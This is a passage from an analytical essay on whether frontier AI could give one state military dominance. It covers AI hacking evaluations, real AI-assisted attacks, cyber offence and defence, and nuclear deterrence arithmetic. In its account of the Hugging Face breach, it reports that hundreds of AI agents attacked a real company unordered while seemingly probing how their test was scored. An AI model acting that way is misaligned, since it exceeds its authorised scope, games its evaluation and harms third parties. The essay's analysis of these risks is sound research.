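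AISI also measures how fast models improve. It gives them many shorter hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon doubled every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. These rates amount to almost threefold and almost sixfold growth per year, respectively. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

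These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It gave each model only 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per task, compared with up to 100 million on its ranges, so the horizons understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Data from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that AISI's result is a fluke of its task list.

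### The "Critical" rating and the hardened range

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety framework. In September it gave Astra that rating, making it the first model to receive it. To be rated Critical, a model must be able to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

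Both conditions go well beyond partial automation. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and rated its own product. It has a commercial reason to make the model sound powerful, although the rating also obliged it to restrict sales.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported more mixed results. Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attack challenges, compared with 94 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in all its challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 percent for Sol. But Astra scored 52 percent on evading detection, compared with 51 percent for Sol. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

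AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, seems to contradict this. It describes a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing commercially sensitive research. The range has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to take administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

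A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in 12 out of 12 attempts about one time in 20, so this result does not prove that the model always wins. But it is much stronger than the 3 out of 10 on an easier network eight months earlier. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that a model solved it on the first attempt. AISI also saw both Astra models do original research during the attack, forming hypotheses and running experiments, which it had not seen in earlier tests.

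Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, an attacker could make 1,000 such attempts at once for $168,000, and no human team can work on 1,000 networks at once. If the result carried over to real networks, GPT-6.2 Astra would already be superhuman in scale. The result doesn't show whether it is also better than an elite team at breaking into a single difficult target. Testing that would require such a team to attack the same range.

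### What a range without defenders cannot show

Zero Energy ran automated protection software but had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm, disconnect a machine or remove an intruder. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a real security team about two working shifts to notice something. The earlier ranges were easier still, because they had no active defences and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. Such tests can show that a model can find a route through a network, but not that it could follow that route while a security team was looking for the model. Irregular's evasion scores are therefore important, because evasion is the skill an attacker needs most against a staffed network. Those scores barely improved from Sol to Astra.

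AISI lists other differences from a real attack. A configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than the designers had planned, though without login credentials. One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. These conditions, and the different meanings testers give to "hardened", probably account for much of the difference between AISI's result and Irregular's.

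But some of the conditions made the test harder. The models might have done better with guidance from a human expert, better supporting software or a larger budget. AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' skill, but their success rate against real companies may not be higher than in the simulation, since a real company may have defenders.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models might be able to break into some British company networks on their own. A military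 headquarters should be harder to break into than an average company, although armed forces also run a lot of old software.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. It said the group had targeted about 30 organisations worldwide and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of key decisions. The campaign therefore fell between partial automation and autonomous operation. Its goal was to collect information, which is much easier than disabling a system on a chosen day.

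Bahrami and colleagues describe an earlier campaign that also involved Claude and an attacker Anthropic considered Chinese. It lasted nine months and compromised major Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic judged that the purpose was again to gather intelligence, though access to such a wide range of targets could also be useful preparation for sabotage. Almost all the details of both campaigns come from Anthropic, which sees how customers use its models but may see much less of what happens inside the victims' networks.

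The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to a fully autonomous operation. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026), OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers for the test. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had ordered them to attack Hugging Face. The breach shows that a large group of agents can coordinate an attack on a real company without human direction. OpenAI says that Astra, its stronger model, wasn't involved. The breach also casts doubt on the assumption that a leader's AI would attack only what the leader wanted. But Hugging Face detected the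 intrusion within days, and the attack did not disable a state or an army.

More recent cases are harder to interpret. In late November 2026, an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions led the government to take online welfare and pension services offline as a precaution, though payments continued. In *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Martin (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham blamed AI without explaining what it had done, and that his office was more cautious. The Jakarta Post also mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

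The NCSC has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. However, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, it found that the attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness and doing nothing that ordinary attackers could not do, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks of all kinds and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. This is a serious and growing burden on the country, but Britain's armed forces and most of its economy kept working throughout.

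Bahrami and colleagues, who think AI is turning cyberattacks into strategic weapons, acknowledge that there is no complete public example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign. There is also no public evidence that AI-enabled hacking has paralyzed a military. So far, there is evidence that AI has partly automated real attacks and has operated autonomously in simulations and at least one real breach. The case that AI can hack at superhuman scale is strong, but superhuman skill remains unproven.

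### Why cyber force has rarely decided wars

States have used cyberattacks in conflicts for more than 30 years, and these attacks have mostly stolen secrets or helped other forces win. Bahrami and colleagues point to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which began with cyberattacks on Ukrainian communications and energy systems. The damage was limited and Ukraine recovered quickly. Russia later used its hackers mostly to gather intelligence for missile and drone strikes. Bahrami and colleagues attribute most past disappointments with cyberattacks to the limits of human labour, which they expect AI to remove. Their argument is convincing for some obstacles but not all.

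An attacker who wants to disable a military system in wartime usually has to break in long beforehand and stay hidden. A routine update or equipment replacement can cut off that access, even if nobody has noticed the intruder. A team of people can maintain only so many footholds, whereas AI could watch thousands and find a new way in whenever it lost one. In peacetime, a superhuman attacker would therefore largely solve the problem of lost access. In a crisis it might have less time to get back in, because a defender who disconnects a network at the first sign of war could shut the attacker out for good.

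Using a flaw also reveals it, because defenders who see the attack can study it, repair the flaw and warn others. Similarly, a state can't easily threaten a rival with a specific cyberattack, since describing it would help the rival prevent it. Bahrami and colleagues argue that this matters less if AI can keep finding new flaws, because the threat is then the system that finds them rather than any single attack. They are probably right as long as plenty of flaws are left to find. A leader planning one decisive attack would care even less about revealing its methods, unless that attack failed.

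Many military systems, most importantly nuclear command systems, are hard to reach because they are isolated from the internet. Isolation can fail, as it did when Stuxnet, a sabotage program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009. But however intelligent the AI, the attacker still needs a person, a supplier or a piece of equipment to cross the gap, which takes time and risks detection. AI might be better at recruiting insiders or finding a careless supplier, but of the five obstacles, this is among those it would change least. AISI's ranges provide little evidence about this obstacle, because the models start with a connection to the network they attack.

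Commanders also need cyberattacks to take effect on time. A spy can steal a file this month or next, but a pilot needs the radar to fail as the aircraft approaches. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so gaining one usually means losing some of the others. Stuxnet avoided the timing problem because its operators didn't need a particular centrifuge to break on a particular day. The United States came closer to a timed effect in January 2026, when Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered Venezuela. But that was a single operation against a much weaker country, and special forces decided its outcome.

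AI that adapts quickly to a changing target should improve this trade-off. It would still struggle to prove in advance that an attack would work, since it could rehearse only on its own copy of the rival's network. Suppose a leader must disable 50 air-defence sites at once, each with a 95 percent chance of success. On average two or three sites would keep working, and if the outcomes were independent, the chance of disabling all 50 would be only 8 percent. If the sites all ran the same software, they would be more likely to fail together, but also more likely to survive together. After the attack, the leader would have to work out which radars were disabled and which the defender had merely switched off.

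Finally, people repair the damage hackers do. Bahrami and colleagues describe an attack in October 2021, which they attribute to Israel, that disabled about 80 percent of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations. Another attack in December 2023 disabled about 70 percent. Bahrami and colleagues see the second attack as a sign of strategic power, because Iran had had two years to improve its defences. It is also a sign of limited power, because Iran had evidently restored the stations in between. Neither attack ended Iran's nuclear programme, which Israel bombed in June 2025.

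Bahrami and colleagues propose judging such campaigns by the speed of attack relative to the speed of recovery. For example, if an attacker disables 100 systems a day and each takes three days to restore, about 300 will be down at any time. If AI lets the attacker disable 1,000 a day, about 3,000 will be down, unless the defender also uses AI to cut recovery to a few hours. A superhuman attacker could therefore keep a country's banks or power grid offline for much longer than past attackers did, especially if the defender kept restoring systems without fixing their flaws.

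But even a long outage leaves most of the rival's soldiers, vehicles and missiles intact, and some of these work with little or no networking. The attacker would have to destroy or capture them before they recovered. A short lead gives it no time to build a robot army, so it would have to use its existing conventional forces. Hacking could make those forces much more effective, but the attacker would still need them to occupy the rival's capital.

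### Attack against defence

Specialists disagree on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, partly because they mean different things by the offence–defence balance. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) points out that the term can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, or how much influence they give the attacker. If attackers stole a great deal but destroyed little, the balance would favour offence by some of these measures and defence by others. Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, along with 48 more general claims about cyber conflict. He identified 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict and concluded that no single answer covers them all.

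Two of the arguments he collected can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. The first, that an attacker needs only one success, is about getting into a network. The second, that an attacker must penetrate every layer of defence, is about what happens next. Suppose a network has 100 possible entry points, each with a 2 percent chance of letting the attacker in. The attacker has an 87 percent chance of getting through at least one. If it must then pass five independent layers with a 50 percent chance at each, its overall chance is less than 3 percent. If better AI raises the chance at each layer to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to about 51 percent. The defender could reverse much of this increase by using AI to close entry points and add layers.

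Defenders have already gained a lot from AI. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws in its Firefox browser much faster than before. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for flaws in its own research platform and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the widely used SQLite database software that attackers were about to exploit, and according to Bahrami and colleagues, it was fixed within 48 hours. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also offers vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

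RAND's study of future warfare found that AI may favour cyber defence in the long term. One plausible reason is that a given piece of software has a limited number of serious flaws, and its developer can search for them before release, with full access to the code. But attackers can exploit flaws until they are fixed, and in DARPA's competition AI patched about four of every five it found. Even after a developer has written a repair, thousands of organisations still have to install it, and some old industrial equipment can't accept one at all. Bahrami and colleagues expect offence to have the advantage for now, because attackers can deploy AI without waiting for the purchasing rules and compliance checks that slow defenders.

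### The botnet warning

In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely. His deadline falls between March and September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

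Several security specialists told Sabin, a reporter at the news site Axios, that they did not believe Amodei. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that an ordinary botnet costs the attacker almost nothing because it runs on its victims' machines, but AI agents need models and a great deal of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and an attacker who uses an open model has to pay for the computing. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would happen.

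Others thought the danger was real even if the wording was too strong. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few software providers that many organisations use. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, which sells IT and security software, said thousands of agents making merely adequate decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Nearly everyone in this argument sells either AI or protection against hackers, so commercial interest does not clearly favour one side.

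Lee's objection is strong against criminals but weaker against a state or a large AI company. At the median cost of a Zero Energy run, a million network compromises would cost $168 million, which a major government could easily afford. The agents might also steal computing power from the data centres they entered, although the owners would probably notice. Dhamani's objection is stronger. Attacks that would compromise a million similar networks would fail against a million different ones, and the failures would warn everyone else. Sabin adds that Amodei seemed to be extrapolating from the Hugging Face breach, which involved one company and agents without their usual safeguards. The evidence makes an expensive worldwide outbreak much more plausible than lasting control of the entire internet.

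Even a successful botnet of this kind would be a poor tool for conquest. It would harm the attacker's economy and allies as well as the rival's, and it might miss the isolated military networks that matter most in a war.

### Equals, leaders and laggards

Much of the debate about offence and defence assumes that both sides have similar AI. Each can then search its own systems for the flaws the other would use, and the outcome depends largely on who repairs them faster. RAND's long-term optimism about defence makes most sense under this assumption. In the dominance scenario, however, a leader attacks a laggard, and the laggard could be helpless even if defence has the advantage between equals.

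The Zero Energy results give some idea of how much a lead might matter. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that GPT-6 Astra always defeated, though the two models come from the same company and are only one generation apart. A country with nothing better than Sol to check such a network might well conclude that there was no way in, and an attacker with Astra would find one. The comparison is imperfect, because finding a route is not quite the same task as defending against it, but it suggests that a modest gap in general ability can be the difference between no success and complete success against a particular target. AISI's range also resembles a leader's attack on a laggard more than a contest between equals, because its defences are fixed and no one responds to the attack.

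Bahrami and colleagues find that cyberattacks have had battlefield effects only when the attacker was far stronger, as Russia was against Georgia in 2008 and the United States was against the Islamic State group in 2016. When the two sides were more evenly matched, as in Ukraine, the effects were small. Even when the attacker was far stronger, cyberattacks supported the main effort and did not decide the outcome. Those attackers already had overwhelming conventional forces, so we can't tell from these cases whether a large lead in hacking alone would be enough to beat a strong army.

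A laggard would also benefit from some of the leader's defensive work, because much of the world runs on the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment. If the leader finds a serious flaw in one of them and has the maker release a fix, the laggard gets the fix too. If the leader keeps the flaw secret to use in attacks, its own companies and armed forces remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. It could quietly fix only its military systems, but then many more people would have to keep the secret. A laggard that used its own domestic software would not benefit from the leader's fixes, and the leader could keep flaws in that software secret without leaving its own systems exposed. Secrecy would also be safer for a leader so far ahead that nobody else could find the flaw, but according to Haigh, AISI estimates that openly available models trail the frontier by only four to six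 months.

The laggard can also defend itself without advanced AI by disconnecting important systems, keeping spare equipment switched off, returning to manual controls and giving local commanders orders to follow if communications fail. Even a better model can't hack a radio that is switched off and locked away. But these measures have drawbacks. An air-defence network, for example, can track an attack far better when its radars share data than when each works alone. If the laggard disconnected its radars for fear of the leader's hackers, the leader would have weakened the laggard's defences without launching an attack.

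## Whether nuclear retaliation would still protect the weaker side

A country that has lost its radars and networks to hackers can still deter an invasion if it can destroy the invader's cities. To do that, it only has to get a few warheads through, even if it can't win a battle or match the leader's technology. Nuclear retaliation is therefore the hardest test of the argument for AI dominance.

Nuclear retaliation could probably still protect the weaker side, according to Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, they followed the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis in arguing that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war.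 The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength. Neither advantage has forced Moscow or Pyongyang to give way on matters they consider vital, so an AI boom that only made the leader richer would probably not force a weaker nuclear power to give way either.

However, deterrence protects only vital interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. A country with far better AI could therefore win one proxy war after another. They conclude that if the United States lost the AI race but kept its deterrent, it would lose the ability to police the world but could still defend its own territory.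 That would be a severe loss, but the winner would still be far from dominating the world.

A patient leading state might also take what it wanted in small steps. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, describes a strategy of modest demands, deniable sabotage and propaganda that persuades the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. No single step would justify a nuclear war. But the leading state would have to judge its rival correctly every time, and nobody can predict which demand would provoke retaliation, since leaders also react to domestic politics and wounded pride.

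### What has to survive

States protect their weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which the United States has avoided because Americans would not want nuclear weapons on their roads.

These forces are much more exposed in peacetime than in a crisis. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that the trucks are normally in their garrisons, the bombers on their airfields and most submarines in port, so only the few submarines at sea are in unknown positions. He therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. Once a government expects trouble, it can send out its trucks and submarines, which makes an attack far harder.

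Winter-Levy and Lalwani distinguish three ways to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the command system that would order their use, or intercept the missiles after launch. It could also combine these methods.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

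AI could help find submarines by combining signals too faint to mean much separately, such as sonar readings, the small magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes. Other satellites would scan the water with lasers, which he says can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He concedes that both kinds of satellite would catch only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine.

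Those drones are the weakest part of the plan. Most have little endurance, and they can't easily send reports through water without revealing themselves. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was a senior Pentagon official until 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that detecting even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would require too many sensors for better AI alone to be enough. Batteries and electronics would have to improve too. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their navies can interfere with foreign sensors. A defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as a decoy. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, suggests using drones that imitate a submarine's signature.

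From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale says it could track almost all the ones that carried ballistic missiles, while Winter-Levy says it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Both could be right, because even one surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale says eight or nine American missile submarines are usually at sea. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one would still miss at least one about a third of the time. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

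Truck-mounted missiles are easier to see, but their crews hide them under bridges, in tunnels and beneath netting, and move them at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding them than to finding submarines, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software that narrows down a launcher's position also reduces the area that the attacker must bombard.

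Even a perfect sighting goes out of date while the missile is in flight. During the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, a truck-mounted launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction could move up to 30 kilometres, which leaves an area of about 2,800 square kilometres where it could be. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in ten minutes, which cuts the area to about 310 square kilometres. Roads would limit where the truck could go, and being able to redirect warheads in flight would help the attacker further. An armed drone overhead could strike almost at once, but the attacker would need one above every launcher, deep inside a defended country.

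The defender's countermeasures are often cheap. The area a truck could have reached grows with the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the area. Lalwani also mentions netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. None of these requires AI as good as the attacker's, although better software would identify the cruder decoys.

### Disabling command and control

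An attacker that can't find every weapon could try to stop the order to fire. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 components according to Lalwani, and more than 250 according to the Modern War Institute. They include warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI would do little to help an attacker disable some of them. Certain command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct nuclear hit, so locating them would not help. The attacker also couldn't simply hack the weapons because, as Goldstein and Salib point out, they are not connected to a network.

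Hackers would instead have to attack the systems that carry warnings and orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence and the hardest to assess. A temporary disruption might be enough. To launch on warning, meaning before the first enemy warhead lands, a state must detect the attack, inform its leaders, reach a decision, send the codes, fire the missiles and get them clear of their silos. Pimpale observes that a long enough delay at any step would leave the missiles in the ground.

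Submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could reach most silos in about ten minutes. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in 2006 that Russia's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. Pimpale therefore thinks an attacker could defeat launch on warning largely with existing weapons. But submarines at sea and any missile trucks already on patrol would survive. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an attack on the defender's command system could give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for them, so it would not have to destroy everything at once.

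The obstacles to wartime hacking are greatest when the target is a nuclear arsenal. A state is likely to protect its nuclear networks better than any others, and it might interpret an intrusion, or even a rehearsal of one, as the start of a nuclear attack.

Nuclear states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. It may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for the same purpose. Winter-Levy says it was designed to retaliate automatically, while Pimpale says it only passed launch authority to officers in a bunker, who would then decide whether to launch. Either way, killing the leadership or cutting its communications would not reliably prevent a response.

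### Intercepting what is launched

Missile defence needs to stop only the weapons that survive the first two kinds of attack, but that is still difficult. An intercontinental missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys that cost far less than the interceptors fired at them. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against such missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. Each would have about a 4 percent chance of getting through, so there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one did, even without decoys.

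Another method is to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release any decoys. This phase lasts only minutes, so some interceptors must always be close by. Interceptors in orbit can't hover over one country, so the attacker would need them all around the planet. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600. Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000. At 1,600 per missile, that would stop about 62 missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if they accelerated faster than the Hwasong-18. It might stop the few missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not an intact arsenal of hundreds.

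Aschenbrenner is more optimistic about missile defence. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through. Winter-Levy adds that protecting parts of a small country from regional rockets is vastly easier than protecting the whole United States from Russia or China. He says Washington is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's.

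AI could improve missile defense by telling warheads from decoys and designing lighter interceptors. But a rival can stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data the software learns from. It could also deliver a bomb without a missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port. Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate option, in which the weaker state threatens to set off its stockpile at home and ruin the attacker through nuclear winter. No interceptor could stop that, but it would ruin the weaker state too, so the threat is believable only from a government that expects to be destroyed anyway.

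### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker strikes 600 weapons and destroys each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, six survive (600 × 0.01). The chance that none survives is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, which is about 0.24 percent, or roughly one in 400. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate *p* of about 99.991 percent per weapon (from *p*⁶⁰⁰ = 0.95), or about one failure in 11,700 attempts.

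China's arsenal is now slightly larger than that, with 620 warheads according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026). In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. The United States and Russia have more than 1,700 deployed warheads each, with thousands more in storage, according to SIPRI figures reported by The News. DW puts North Korea's total at about 60.

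| Target | Warheads | Average survivors if the attacker destroys 99% | Chance that none survives | Success rate needed for a 95% chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 0.6 | 55% | 99.91% |
| China | 620 | 6.2 | 0.20% | 99.992% |
| United States or Russia, deployed warheads only | 1,700 | 17 | 1 in 26 million | 99.997% |

The table treats every warhead as a separate target, which overstates the attacker's difficulty, because many warheads share a submarine, a base or a missile. Suppose China's 620 were spread evenly over 100 places, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying everything at each. An average of 6.2 warheads would still survive, but the chance that none survived would rise from 0.2 percent to 37 percent. A defender can therefore greatly improve the chance that some warheads survive by spreading out the ones it already has.

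The attacker also needs enough weapons. In 2006 Lieber and Press counted 799 points in Russia that the United States would have to hit, and calculated that this would take 2,890 warheads. The United States now deploys far fewer than that, though more accurate missiles would reduce the number needed. Even with its whole arsenal, China could not aim one warhead at each of the 799 points.

Missile defence would greatly improve the attacker's odds. If the attacker destroyed 99 percent of the warheads and intercepted 99 percent of the rest, each warhead would have a one in 10,000 chance of arriving, and the chance that none of China's 620 arrived would be 94 percent. Pimpale therefore considers missile defence essential to the plan. But no existing interceptor system comes near 99 percent against intercontinental missiles with decoys.

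All these calculations assume that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', which would no longer be true if an attack disabled a shared command system. If the attacker had an even chance of disabling the whole system for long enough to prevent any launch, success would mean no retaliation, however many warheads survived, and failure would leave it with the same 0.2 percent chance of escaping retaliation as before. Its overall chance of escaping would be 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.002), or about 50 percent. To get the same odds by destroying weapons one at a time, it would have to raise its success rate against each weapon from 99 to 99.89 percent.

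Separate backups restore some of the independence. If the defender had three unrelated ways to order a launch, and the attacker had an 80 percent chance of blocking each, the attacker would block all three only 51 percent of the time. Shared failures can also ruin the attack, because targeting software that mistakes one decoy for a launcher may make the same mistake across the country.

Strategists disagree on how few nuclear weapons must survive a first strike for the attack to be worthwhile. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest would still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long rested on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a government accepts that reasoning, AI could matter well before it makes a perfect strike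 possible. An authoritarian ruler, or one already at war, might accept more damage than a democracy at peace.

No leader could check the odds in advance, either. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on a capability nobody had ever tested. The United States held back even during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49.

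### The case that AI could make it work

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome these problems. In Situational Awareness, he claims that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage its nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He also mentions inventions nobody has yet conceived, such as a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely.

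Goldstein and Salib accept that Aschenbrenner could be right but warn against assuming that an advanced AI can do anything. Remote deactivation has no known mechanism, so no one can assign it a sensible probability. Batteries would limit tiny drones even more than larger ones, and tiny drones could do nothing about a submarine under the Atlantic. Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a century of progress would probably include some surprises. This is hard to refute, but it is too general to show how large a lead would be enough.

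Pimpale's more specific case does not require superintelligence. He thinks the expense of countering nuclear weapons has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. Radar constellations, underwater drones and space-based interceptors all use known technology but cost too much in the necessary numbers. He argues that by the mid-2030s, AI that automates engineering and office work could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the country that has it. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt to build these systems on the scale required.

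Pimpale relies mainly on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side that builds missiles wins the spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. But he forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the leader would probably need several interceptors for each missile. A much richer country might still win at that ratio by outspending its rival.

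The evidence for a tenfold cost reduction is also incomplete. Pimpale uses the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made all of this free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the original total, making rockets two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of engineering and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Large savings are therefore plausible for specialised components, but less so for fuel, metal and the work of assembling and launching 100,000 interceptors.

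He adds that AI could weaken the moral barrier to a first strike. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which might reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands. But if a single submarine survived and fired, the deaths would again run into the millions.

### Whether the weaker side could adapt in time

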